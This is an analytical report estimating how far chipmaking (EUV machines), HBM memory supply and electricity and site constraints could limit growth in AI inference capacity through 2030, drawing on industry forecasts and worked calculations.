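Patel's number of wafers per gigawatt may also be too high. Epoch AI's 12% share corresponds to about 400,000 logic wafers in 2025, when vendors delivered enough accelerators for roughly 15 GW of data centers. That is under 30,000 wafers per gigawatt, half of Patel's figure. The two figures probably differ partly because they count different chips. Epoch AI includes only the accelerators, while a Rubin system also contains processors and network chips that TSMC makes on the 3-nanometer process.

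By Patel's estimate, three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data center capacity that they make possible costs about $50 billion. Buyers could therefore pay ASML several times as much without adding much to their total cost. Patel argues that higher prices wouldn't raise output quickly, because suppliers such as the optics maker Zeiss rely on small numbers of highly specialized workers. He also says that ASML and its suppliers have underestimated AI demand. They can revise their forecasts faster than they can add specialized workers, and ASML's new plans suggest that they are already doing so.

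### Why Enverus expects only 25 GW

*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) reports that the energy research firm Enverus also starts from EUV capacity but forecasts only 25 GW of AI chip output in 2030, within a range of 18 to 35 GW. The 25 GW forecast is an eighth of Patel's ceiling.

Most of the gap comes from AI's share of EUV passes. Patel calculates his 200 GW ceiling by assuming that AI gets all of them, which he says won't happen. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% in 2025 and expects about 30% by 2030. It reasons that chipmakers have already committed their existing capacity to other customers, so AI output has to grow mainly through new machines. A 30% share of Patel's ceiling is 60 GW.

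Different units probably explain most of the remaining gap. Patel counts data center capacity, but Enverus seems to count only the power of the chips. Its 2023 figure of 1.2 GW is close to the total rated power of the accelerators in Epoch AI's sales data for that year, roughly 1 GW. A data center draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, so 60 GW of data center capacity corresponds to about 30 GW of chips. This is within Enverus's range, so the two estimates largely agree about how much EUV machines can produce but differ on how much of that output AI will get.

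Enverus expects AI to use 30% of EUV capacity in 2030, which looks too low. In the year to June 2026, vendors delivered accelerators rated at about 11 GW, enough for about 22 GW of data centers. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt of data centers, making those chips would take 77 machines, or 26–31% of the 250 to 300 that Patel counted. The true share was probably somewhat lower, because most of the chips were made with older processes that need fewer EUV passes, but AI may already be close to 30%.

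The DIGITIMES forecast supports the same conclusion. At an average of one kilowatt each, 26 million accelerators would be rated at 26 GW, exceeding Enverus's 2030 base case three years early. One kilowatt is a cautious assumption, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed it.

Patel's ceiling could still limit the faster growth paths. If the installed stock grew 2.25-fold a year and computing per watt improved 1.4-fold a year, the world would need about 110 GW of new data center capacity in 2030. On Patel's figures, that would take more than half of all EUV passes. If computing per watt improved only 1.25-fold a year, the world would need about 220 GW, which is above the ceiling.

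### Ways around the limit

The easiest way to raise the ceiling is to get more exposures from each machine. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, is rated at 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use. A 13% gain across all 700 machines would lift Patel's ceiling to about 225 GW. He left out such improvements for simplicity, though he mentions ASML's plan to double the power of its light source, which could have a much larger effect.

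ASML's High-NA machines, which print finer features, will help less before 2030. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses them in volume production for some of its PC processors, but TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030.

Manufacturers could also make AI chips on older processes. Patel's interviewer points out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the much newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could reuse on a 7-nanometer chip.

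Patel replies that comparing chips by raw arithmetic speed understates the difference, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, about one terabyte per second between neighboring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Spreading a model over more, weaker chips therefore slows it down. As evidence, he says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper on two large open models when each user receives 100 tokens per second.

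But as Patel notes, Hopper and Blackwell use the same process generation. So the 20-fold gain came mostly from networking and other design changes, some of which Nvidia could bring to a 7-nanometer chip. Patel accepts that buyers may turn to older processes if computing becomes valuable enough. Such chips would need fewer EUV passes or none, but would still draw on the same supply of HBM and packaging. They would use more power for the same work, so they would raise world capacity by a larger percentage in gigawatts than in H100e.

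Chiplets, smaller dies that work together in one package, could recover some of the speed that older chips lose in moving data. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC already makes CoWoS packages 5.5 times the size of a single exposure field, with yields above 98%, and plans packages 14 times that size for 2028. Huawei has joined two dies in one of its Ascend chips to make up for its older process. But chiplets use more packaging capacity, and they work equally well with 3-nanometer dies, so they do little to close the gap between old processes and new ones. They also don't reduce the number of EUV passes that a given area of advanced silicon needs.

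Chinese factories could add supply that doesn't depend on EUV. They make 7-nanometer chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type of lithography machine that they buy from ASML. Patel expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark". He also expects it to have working EUV machines by then, but not to produce many of them. ASML took five to seven years after its first working machines to get EUV into mass production. If China takes anywhere near as long, its own EUV machines will add almost nothing to world chip output before the mid-2030s.

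## The case that memory sets the limit

HBM can limit inference capacity in two ways. Nearly every large accelerator needs it, so a shortage of HBM means fewer accelerators. The amount of HBM on each accelerator also limits how many models and contexts the accelerator can hold at once, however fast its processor is.

Executives at memory makers are the most confident that memory will stay scarce. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Memory makers gain when customers believe this, so such statements are weak evidence on their own. But customers have paid large deposits to secure supply years ahead, and because of how HBM is made, output responds slowly to high prices.

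### How manufacturers build an HBM stack

An HBM stack consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, which handles traffic with the processor. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each DRAM die and fills them with metal to form vertical connections, called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the dies thin, bonds them into a stack, and tests the stack before sending it on for packaging.

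The vias allow a very wide connection. By Patel's figures, a stack of HBM4, the generation used in Nvidia's Rubin, has 2,048 data lines along 11 to 13 millimeters of the processor's edge. Each line carries about 10 billion bits per second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, would have 64 or 128 lines along the same edge and deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes per second. An accelerator with DDR5 instead of HBM would spend most of decode waiting for data.

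Stacking also compounds small failure rates. If each layer had a 99% chance of being stacked without a failure, 92% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 89% of twelve-layer ones, and each failed stack would also waste its good dies. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its HBM4 yields had beaten its plan and it had raised its target, according to 이 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향"*.

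A wafer yields far fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM because of the stacking losses and because the vias and wide interface take up space that could hold memory cells. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra put the ratio of DDR5 bits to HBM bits per wafer at three to one. By June 2026, Micron put it at more than three to one (S&P Global, 2026), while Patel puts it at about four to one. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each generation. Samsung's explanation is that its next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies and need more wiring steps, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

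SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, mainly because they survived in the DRAM business. DRAM fabs are very expensive, and prices have repeatedly collapsed when several makers expanded together. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. A new entrant would need an up-to-date DRAM process, which takes years to develop, and good yields in stacking. Its stacks would then have to pass each accelerator designer's tests. DRAM also needs a different mix of machines from logic, and Patel points out that converting a fab from one to the other takes a long time.

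### How short supply is

Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of AI chip designers' component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

The rise in HBM's share is probably real. Allowing for uncertainty in the cost of HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates the share at 48–56% for the earlier quarter and 60–67% for the later one. The ranges would overlap only if the cost estimates for HBM and for all the other components were off in opposite directions. But a growing share of cost doesn't prove a shortage, because newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has about 290 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100.

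Orders for the coming years are better evidence. The table combines what the three companies told investors in September and October 2026 with the fab dates Micron gave in December 2025. The SK Hynix entries draw on Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) and 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). The Samsung entries draw on 권, and the Micron entries draw on 鲍's *美光电话会* (2026) and Micron's own remarks.

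| Company | Output already sold or committed | New capacity | Expected length of the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation | First fab at Yongin ramps up in 2027 | Until 2030 |
| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | HBM4E in volume from the first half of 2027 | At least through 2028 |
| Micron | Over 75% of 2027 output, including most of its HBM | Fabs in Idaho in mid-2027 and late 2028, and in New York from 2030 | No end in sight; fiscal 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 |

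Total DRAM output is growing much more slowly than deliveries of AI computing power, which have been growing by well over 100% a year. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits in 2026. For 2027, SK Hynix expects growth in the mid-20% range, and the research firm TrendForce expects 24%, according to TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026). HBM output can keep up with AI computing power only if manufacturers shift wafers from other kinds of DRAM, and each extra bit of HBM means making three or four fewer bits of those. They still have a good deal of production left to shift. Patel says that consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand, though phone and PC makers are already paying much more for memory.

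Makers can't add wafers quickly because they stopped building fabs when they were losing money in 2023. Patel says that the recovery didn't look convincing until 2025, that makers then needed several months to start construction, and that a fab takes two years to build. He says the main constraint in 2026 and 2027 is the lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, and that EUV machines become a constraint later in the decade. Micron's spending plans fit this timing. The company is raising its capital spending to about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, nearly as much as in the whole of fiscal 2026. Most of the increase will pay for construction of cleanroom space that becomes available in late 2028 and after, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

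The size of the shortage is harder to judge than its existence. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. But these requests could overstate demand considerably, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need, and a buyer may ask all three makers for the same memory. The $32 billion that customers have committed to Micron, mostly in cash deposits, is stronger evidence of demand. They committed it under 26 long-term agreements, some running to 2031, that require them to pay for their share of output even if they don't take it.

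### How many models and contexts fit

The memory in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks gives a rough idea of how many models the installed stock can hold. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, on Epoch AI's figures, with 13.4 and 20.7 terabytes of HBM each:

*27,000 × 13.4 TB + 21,000 × 20.7 TB = 796,500 TB*

That is about 800 petabytes, enough to hold about 1.6 million copies of Kimi K2.6's 500-gigabyte weights. None of these copies could serve any requests, because the weights would leave no memory for context.

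An operator would do better to keep one set of weights in each rack and use the rest of the memory for context. The 48,000 sets would then take up 24,000 terabytes, or 3% of the total, and leave 772,500 terabytes free. At 35 kilobytes per token, a context of 128,000 tokens needs 4.48 gigabytes:

*772,500 TB ÷ 4.48 GB ≈ 172 million contexts*

Each GB200 rack would hold about 2,900 of these contexts in memory and each GB300 rack about 4,500, but the racks couldn't generate output for all of them at a useful speed.

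The result depends heavily on context length and model size. The racks would hold about 2.8 billion contexts of 8,000 tokens, but only 22 million contexts of a million tokens, the longest that some leading models accept. Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the best proprietary models. Its developer charges less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's price per output token, and Epoch AI guesses from the prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger, even after allowing for OpenAI's higher profit margin. For a model with ten times the weights and ten times the cache per token, one set of weights per rack would fill 30% of the memory, and the rest would hold about 12 million contexts of 128,000 tokens.

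Even in that case, the racks sold by the end of 2025 had room for millions of instances. A memory shortage can slow growth in that number, but storage space alone doesn't rule out running millions of copies of an AI system.

### The memory ceiling in 2030

Nvidia's racks hold a little over 90 gigabytes of HBM per H100e. Some other chips, such as the H200, hold more, so 100 gigabytes is a reasonable round average across all accelerators for a projection to 2030. At that average, the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 would hold about 2,000 petabytes. If vendors deliver 30 million H100e in 2026, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, they will add another 3,000 petabytes.

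How fast HBM output will grow after that is harder to predict. Micron forecast in December 2025 that the HBM market would grow by about 40% a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028. But that forecast is in dollars, and HBM prices have since risen sharply, so it gives little guidance on how many bits of memory will be produced.

In the low case below, HBM output grows 25% a year from 2026, in line with recent forecasts for DRAM as a whole. This is cautious, because TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise again in 2027, and Micron expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for other DRAM through 2028. In the high case, HBM output grows 60% a year. If total DRAM output still grows 25% a year, HBM's share of all DRAM bits would rise 2.7-fold between 2026 and 2030. Its share of wafers would rise even more if each generation keeps using more wafer area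 per bit. To achieve this, memory makers would probably have to switch a large part of the wafers now used for phone and PC memory to HBM.

| | HBM in all accelerators sold | Sets of 500 GB weights, with no context | Contexts of 128,000 tokens, with 3% of memory used for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2,000 PB | 4 million | 430 million |
| End of 2026 | 5,000 PB | 10 million | 1.1 billion |
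| End of 2030, low case | 27,000 PB | 53 million | 5.8 billion |
| End of 2030, high case | 49,000 PB | 99 million | 11 billion |

The table leaves out retirements and assumes all HBM is in large racks, so every figure is somewhat too high. It also uses the same model throughout, although models may grow.

At 100 gigabytes per H100e, there would be enough memory for about 270 million H100e by the end of 2030 in the low case and about 490 million in the high case, so the stock would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year. Both totals are below the 660 million that Dean's rates imply, and far below the 1.2 billion that growth of 2.25 times a year would produce. If accelerators keep their present ratio of memory to computing power, memory is likely to hold growth below the recent trend.

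Faster growth in HBM output looks difficult. Dean expected output to double every year through 2027. If it kept doubling until 2030, HBM's share of all DRAM bits would have to rise more than sixfold in four years. Each HBM bit also takes three or four times the wafer area of an ordinary DRAM bit.

### Spreading the same memory over more chips

Accelerator designers can lower the ratio of memory to computing power, and some are already doing so. Customers of SK Hynix, reportedly including Nvidia, plan to use eight-layer HBM stacks instead of the twelve-layer stacks they had planned. The dies in 100 twelve-layer stacks are enough for 150 eight-layer stacks, so a designer can build 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory. SK Hynix told investors that customers were switching because HBM was scarce, and that moving from twelve layers of HBM4 to eight of HBM4E would reduce a stack's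 capacity by less than a third because each HBM4E die holds more.

SK Hynix has an interest in describing a cut in memory per chip as a sign of strong demand. Its explanation is still plausible, because a chip designer that could get all the HBM it wanted would have little reason to cut memory that its chips need for long contexts.

Thinner stacks let a given supply of HBM support more H100e, but they don't increase the total amount of memory. Reaching 1.2 billion H100e in the high case would leave about 40 gigabytes per H100e, less than half of today's average. Together they would hold the same number of contexts as half a billion H100e with more memory each. Memory could therefore limit long-running agents, which need large caches, even while arithmetic capacity continued to grow quickly.

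### Sharing weights and moving contexts

One objection to a memory ceiling is that instances share weights. In the example with Nvidia's racks, the memory holds 1.6 million instances if each has its own weights and no context, but 172 million with long contexts if they share weights. Multiplying the size of a model's weights by the number of instances therefore overstates the memory needed by a factor of over a hundred. But sharing weights doesn't reduce the memory needed for context, which takes up 97% of the total.

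Better model design can reduce the memory each context needs. Kimi K2.6 already stores a compressed version of each token's data, and Epoch AI's figure assumes one byte per stored value. Storing each value in half a byte would double the number of contexts that fit, if the model still worked well enough. Some of this saving would probably go into longer contexts instead of more instances.

A stronger objection is that many contexts don't need to be in HBM. An agent waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply isn't writing tokens. Patel describes how operators decide how much of the context cache to keep beside the processor and how much to move elsewhere until the agent needs it. He adds that many GPUs don't run with their memory full, because they reach the limits of their arithmetic, memory bandwidth or network first.

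With Micron's low-power DRAM modules, a single rack can hold more than 50 terabytes, enough for about 11,000 contexts of 128,000 tokens. That is two to four times as many as fit in the HBM of an Nvidia rack. Reloading one of these contexts over a link of 128 gigabytes per second would take 35 milliseconds, which is hardly noticeable after a pause of several seconds. But if the processor had to read the context over that link for every token, serving one agent at about 28 tokens per second would use the link's full capacity. Cheaper memory can therefore greatly increase the number of agents with work in progress, as long as most of them are waiting at any moment, but it does little to increase the number that can generate tokens at once.

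Ordinary server DRAM is cheaper than HBM but also scarce, and TrendForce finds that HBM production is squeezing its supply. Moving contexts from HBM to server DRAM still helps, because a wafer yields three or four times as many bits of server DRAM, but both are made in the same fabs. Solid-state drives use a different type of memory, NAND flash, and hold far more. Samsung plans to sell a 256-terabyte drive early in 2027, which could store about 57,000 contexts of 128,000 tokens, though retrieving them would take longer. Mathur (2026) reports in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* that the company expects demand for high-capacity drives to rise as personal AI agents spread.

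### Could memory makers overbuild?

In earlier cycles, high memory prices led several makers to build fabs at the same time. When the fabs opened, supply exceeded demand and prices collapsed. Makers now have an unusually strong incentive to expand. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter to early September 2026, and SK Hynix's operating margin was about 80% in the quarter to September.

Samsung executive Kim Jae-june argued in October 2026 that higher investment in 2027 will add little to output in 2028 because fabs take so long to build and equip (이, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*). He also cited longer waits for equipment and larger HBM dies. This is a good argument against a glut before 2029, and Micron's construction schedule supports it. It has little bearing on 2029 and 2030, when fabs that the three companies are starting now should be in production.

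SK Hynix claims that even then, more fabs won't necessarily increase supply. HBM takes up a growing share of output and needs more processing, while each new DRAM process adds fewer bits per wafer than the last. But these trends only reduce how much a new fab adds, and SK Hynix is preparing to spend significantly more in 2027.

Restraint among the three makers may matter as much as any physical limit. In IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), analyst Soo Kyoum Kim argues that the makers have learned from earlier slumps and now deliberately hold back output. Supply, he writes, "is being managed." He nevertheless expects supply in key segments to stay tight beyond 2027, because he thinks AI demand keeps compounding, whereas demand for phones and PCs used to rise and fall. If he is right about the restraint, the makers are choosing part of the shortage and could end that part faster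 than they could overcome a lack of machines or cleanrooms.

Long-term contracts make a reversal more likely. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under agreements that usually last five years, and Samsung aims to do the same with 60–70% of its 2030 capacity. A maker that lost money on empty fabs in 2023 can build with more confidence when customers have promised to pay. But customers may no longer want the memory in 2030, and if AI revenue disappointed, some would surely try to renegotiate.

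Overbuilding would mostly help inference capacity. If too many new fabs caused a glut, HBM output would come closer to the high case or exceed it, and the makers would bear the losses. A glut would accompany a smaller stock of accelerators only if it came from falling demand for AI, and demand would then set the limit.

China could add supply outside the three companies' control. In October 2026, memory shares fell sharply on news that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was adopting a denser cell design called 4F², according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026). A 4F² cell has an area of four times F squared, where F is the size of the smallest feature that the process can print. Today's cells take up 6F², so the new design could fit up to 50% more bits into the same space. Investors bought the shares back within days, after SK Hynix reported its results. Export restrictions still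 limit the equipment that CXMT can use, and a denser cell wouldn't enable it to stack dies with good yields. Ordinary DRAM from CXMT could help sooner, by supplying phones and PCs and freeing the other makers' wafers for HBM.

The established makers plan to adopt 4F² cells too. Patel expects them to follow with 3D DRAM around the end of the decade or early in the next. 3D DRAM stacks layers of cells within a single die and would produce many more bits for each EUV pass. But makers would have to refit their fabs with very different machines, so it is unlikely to add much to the memory installed by 2030.

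## The case that electricity and sites set the limit

Chipmakers could deliver more accelerators by 2030 than operators can power, because power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centers. The dispute is mainly over how soon companies can bring electricity to particular sites and whether paying more gets it there sooner, not over whether the world has enough energy.

### What a site needs before chips can run

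Most data centers draw power from the grid. Before connecting one, the grid operator studies whether the network can carry the extra load and what it would have to upgrade first. Transformers step the voltage down, and batteries and backup generators cover interruptions. The building also needs a powerful cooling system, because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. The IEA compares the heat from one AI rack to that of 30 gas boilers.

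Most of the waiting times below come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, IEA, April 2026). The transmission line figure is from the IEA's 2025 report and applies to advanced economies.

| What the site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Data center building | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

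Developers can do much of this at the same time, so a site's opening date depends on the slowest item. Cooling equipment isn't on the IEA's timeline of bottlenecks, but Patel says plumbers are scarce as well as electricians. Permit times vary widely by location.

Labor could become a serious problem if construction speeds up. Patel's interviewer notes that about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, at the peak of construction. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take over 400,000 people, and the United States has around 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint", though not the main one. He expects companies to reduce on-site work by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of racks with their power and cooling equipment.

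### The IEA's outlook for 2030

The IEA expects all data centers together to use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That would be about 3% of world demand. AI-focused data centers would triple their use over those five years to about 465 TWh, an average draw of about 53 GW. This implies that growth in their use will slow sharply, from 50% in 2025 to an average of about 25% a year.

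The IEA's model uses the IT industry's forecasts of server shipments, especially of servers with accelerators, to calculate how much electricity those servers will use. In its central projection, the Base Case, yearly accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030.

Three other cases vary the assumptions. Lift-Off assumes stronger demand for AI and that suppliers and regulators clear the bottlenecks over time. Headwinds assumes slower adoption, less investment and more local obstacles. High Efficiency keeps the Base Case's demand for AI but assumes that models and hardware need less electricity. In the 2025 edition, data centers' electricity use in Lift-Off tripled by 2030. Spencer and Singh now put Lift-Off closer to the Base Case until 2030, because of physical shortages and local opposition, and see a greater chance of higher-than-expected use after 2030.

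The projection is weaker evidence for an electricity limit than it first appears, because it is based on forecasts of server shipments and doesn't measure how much power operators could get if more servers were available. One of the shortages Spencer and Singh cite is in memory. They report analysts' estimates that HBM production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, broadly in line with the Base Case.

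The Base Case may also be too low. In that scenario, operators add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. Vendors delivered 11 GW of accelerators in the year to June 2026, which comes to roughly 19 GW when other computing equipment is added at OpenAI's ratio. The two figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but if they are roughly comparable, deliveries have nearly reached the 2030 rate four years early.

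### Are chips already waiting for power?

There is some direct evidence that sites are holding back capacity. Patel said in March 2026 that data center delays had kept Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google from delivering all the capacity they had promised. He also said some cloud companies take six months to deploy GPUs, while others take far less. He didn't say how much of the delay came from power and how much from construction or faulty hardware.

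Rental prices suggest that chips were at least as scarce as power. An operator short of power but not of chips would want to replace its H100s with Blackwell chips, which do about 50% more computing per watt. Patel reports that AI companies were signing new two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy and run over five years. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many buildings designed for H100s can't power or cool the much denser Blackwell racks.

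### Queues are not forecasts

People who think power will run short often point to the queues for grid connections. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had requests from large users for 63 GW in December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026. By August, the total was 474 GW, according to Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW. In Britain, about 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

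Developers will build only a small part of this. Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, a newsletter from an energy advocacy group, compares the Texas queue with estimates from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield:

| Data centers in Texas | Power |
|---|---|
| Operating | about 3.4 GW |
| Under construction | 4.7 GW |
| Planned | nearly 29 GW |
| Requested, at 90% of the queue | about 430 GW |

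Projects under construction amount to about 1% of the data center requests, and adding all the planned ones raises the share to only about 8%. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility commission, as saying in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Part of the excess comes from developers who request power at several sites but intend to build at one. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires developers to disclose duplicate requests within the state, prove that they control the site, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

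Long queues can still slow down real projects, because the grid operator has to study serious and speculative requests alike and can't easily tell which upgrades it will need. A queue of 474 GW is a poor guide to future demand, but it helps explain why a developer with money and a customer may wait years for a connection.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for data centers seeking to connect to the Texas grid until the state had audited them (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). The order had large gaps. ERCOT said it could stop only connections of 75 megawatts or more (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Data centers building their own power plants could go ahead, and so could some in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

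The size threshold would leave much room for inference. By Patel's figures, a Blackwell rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, and losses and cooling add 20 to 30%. A 70-megawatt site could run about 400 to 500 racks, each able to serve a large model by itself. Epoch AI also expects companies to spread large AI workloads across more data centers to make power easier to find.

On September 21, Abbott closed most of the gaps in the pause by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and water permits for data center projects. On-site gas plants need air permits, so the pause now also covered developers who had planned to avoid the grid. In October, two campaign groups found that the agency was still approving some permits. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits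 for data centers*.

Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. The environmental agency still returned to normal reviews on November 16, and its first data center permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the utility commission a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

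The freeze on environmental permits lasted eight weeks, much less than the usual wait for a grid connection. The measures that follow could matter more. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has pledged a moratorium, and legislators have already filed several bills. Abbott had also told the utility commission to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need. The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) predicts that this will mean non-refundable payments, large financial guarantees and long contracts with minimum bills. Such terms would probably help serious developers by driving speculative requests out of the queue.

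### The reply that power is only a matter of price

Patel thinks that American companies will find enough power for AI, even if chipmakers supply 200 GW of chips a year by 2030. He accepts that only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant, and the interviewer puts their combined output at about 60 GW a year for all customers. But Patel counts more than 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment, and a data center can run on less efficient machines.

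Some developers use aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted aircraft engines. Others use piston engines of the kind found in trucks and ships, and Patel says the cloud company Nebius is running ship engines at a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, and can expand production quickly. Solar panels with batteries are another option. Patel expects each of these sources to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade and all of them together to supply hundreds. He thinks about half of all new data center capacity will be "behind the meter", meaning it gets power from its own plant instead of the grid.

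The existing grid could also serve more data centers. Utilities size it for the hottest days of summer, so part of its capacity sits idle for most of the year. Patel estimates that data centers could use another 20% of the American grid, or about 200 GW, if batteries or rarely used gas plants covered the few hours of peak demand. Data centers could instead cut their own demand at those times. Texas already requires new large users to accept disconnection in an emergency. Patel admits that the regulation needed to free up the full 200 GW is "not easy".

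### Power is cheap compared with chips

Buyers can afford very expensive power because it is a small part of what AI computing costs. Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced AI data center, including its chips, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks buyers could pay as much as $3,500 for alternatives.

On-site power also needs spare generators. Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, while a single gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1 GW data center without a grid connection needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more.

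| For a 1 GW data center | Cost |
|---|---|
| The data center, including chips | $40–50 billion |
| 1 GW of gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt | $1.5 billion |
| 1.3–1.7 GW of gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt | $2.0–2.6 billion |
| 1.3–1.7 GW of gas plant at $3,500 per kilowatt | $4.6–6.0 billion |

Even the most expensive plant in the table would add at most 15% to the cost of the data center. An operator willing to accept more interruptions could spend less on spare machines.

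Running costs support the same conclusion. Large industrial users pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power in Texas and Louisiana, while on-site gas power costs roughly $180 to $220 if turbines are available 85% of the time. An H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts of a data center's power, so paying $200 instead of $60 would add about 20 cents to its hourly cost of $1.40. In Patel's milder example, doubling the power price adds 10 cents.

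Delay costs far more than the extra expense of on-site power. A gigawatt of AI capacity rents for $10–13 billion a year, according to Patel's interviewer. If the data center draws 70% of its maximum power on average, on-site power would cost about $0.7–1.0 billion a year more than cheap grid power, or about one month's rent. A developer that can open even a few months earlier by building its own power plant therefore has a strong reason to do so, and can still move to cheaper grid power later.

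The operator of a site in Tennessee, the largest so far to rely mainly on its own generators, did much the same. It installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them back when a 150-megawatt grid connection and a battery of the same size came online.

### What money can't buy quickly

High prices don't help much if manufacturers have already sold their output. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and with a wait of about five years, a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive after 2030. AI companies can still get turbines by outbidding utilities, much as AI chipmakers have bid wafers away from phone makers. Patel says Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and that some early buyers now charge a large premium for turbines they reserved. Outbidding other buyers shifts supply toward AI but adds little to the total.

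Developers plan over 100 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, nearly all of it in the United States, but construction has been slow. The IEA tracked 50 GW of this capacity by satellite and found that in February 2025 developers had not begun work on nearly 90% of it. A year later they still had not begun work on 75%, and the completed share had stayed at about 5%. The IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, and it doubts that building a plant is faster than waiting for a grid connection for large projects.

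The IEA may be underestimating how fast developers will move, since the share of capacity under preparation or construction tripled in that year, from 7% to 21%. But Patel's expectation is hard to reconcile with rapid growth in the chip stock. If the stock grew 2.25-fold and computing per watt improved 1.4-fold each year, AI would need about 240 GW of new capacity between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Half of that would be 120 GW behind the meter, more than four times the IEA's upper figure. If all of it ran on gas, developers would need 160 to 200 GW of generating equipment, including spares, which is well above everything now planned.

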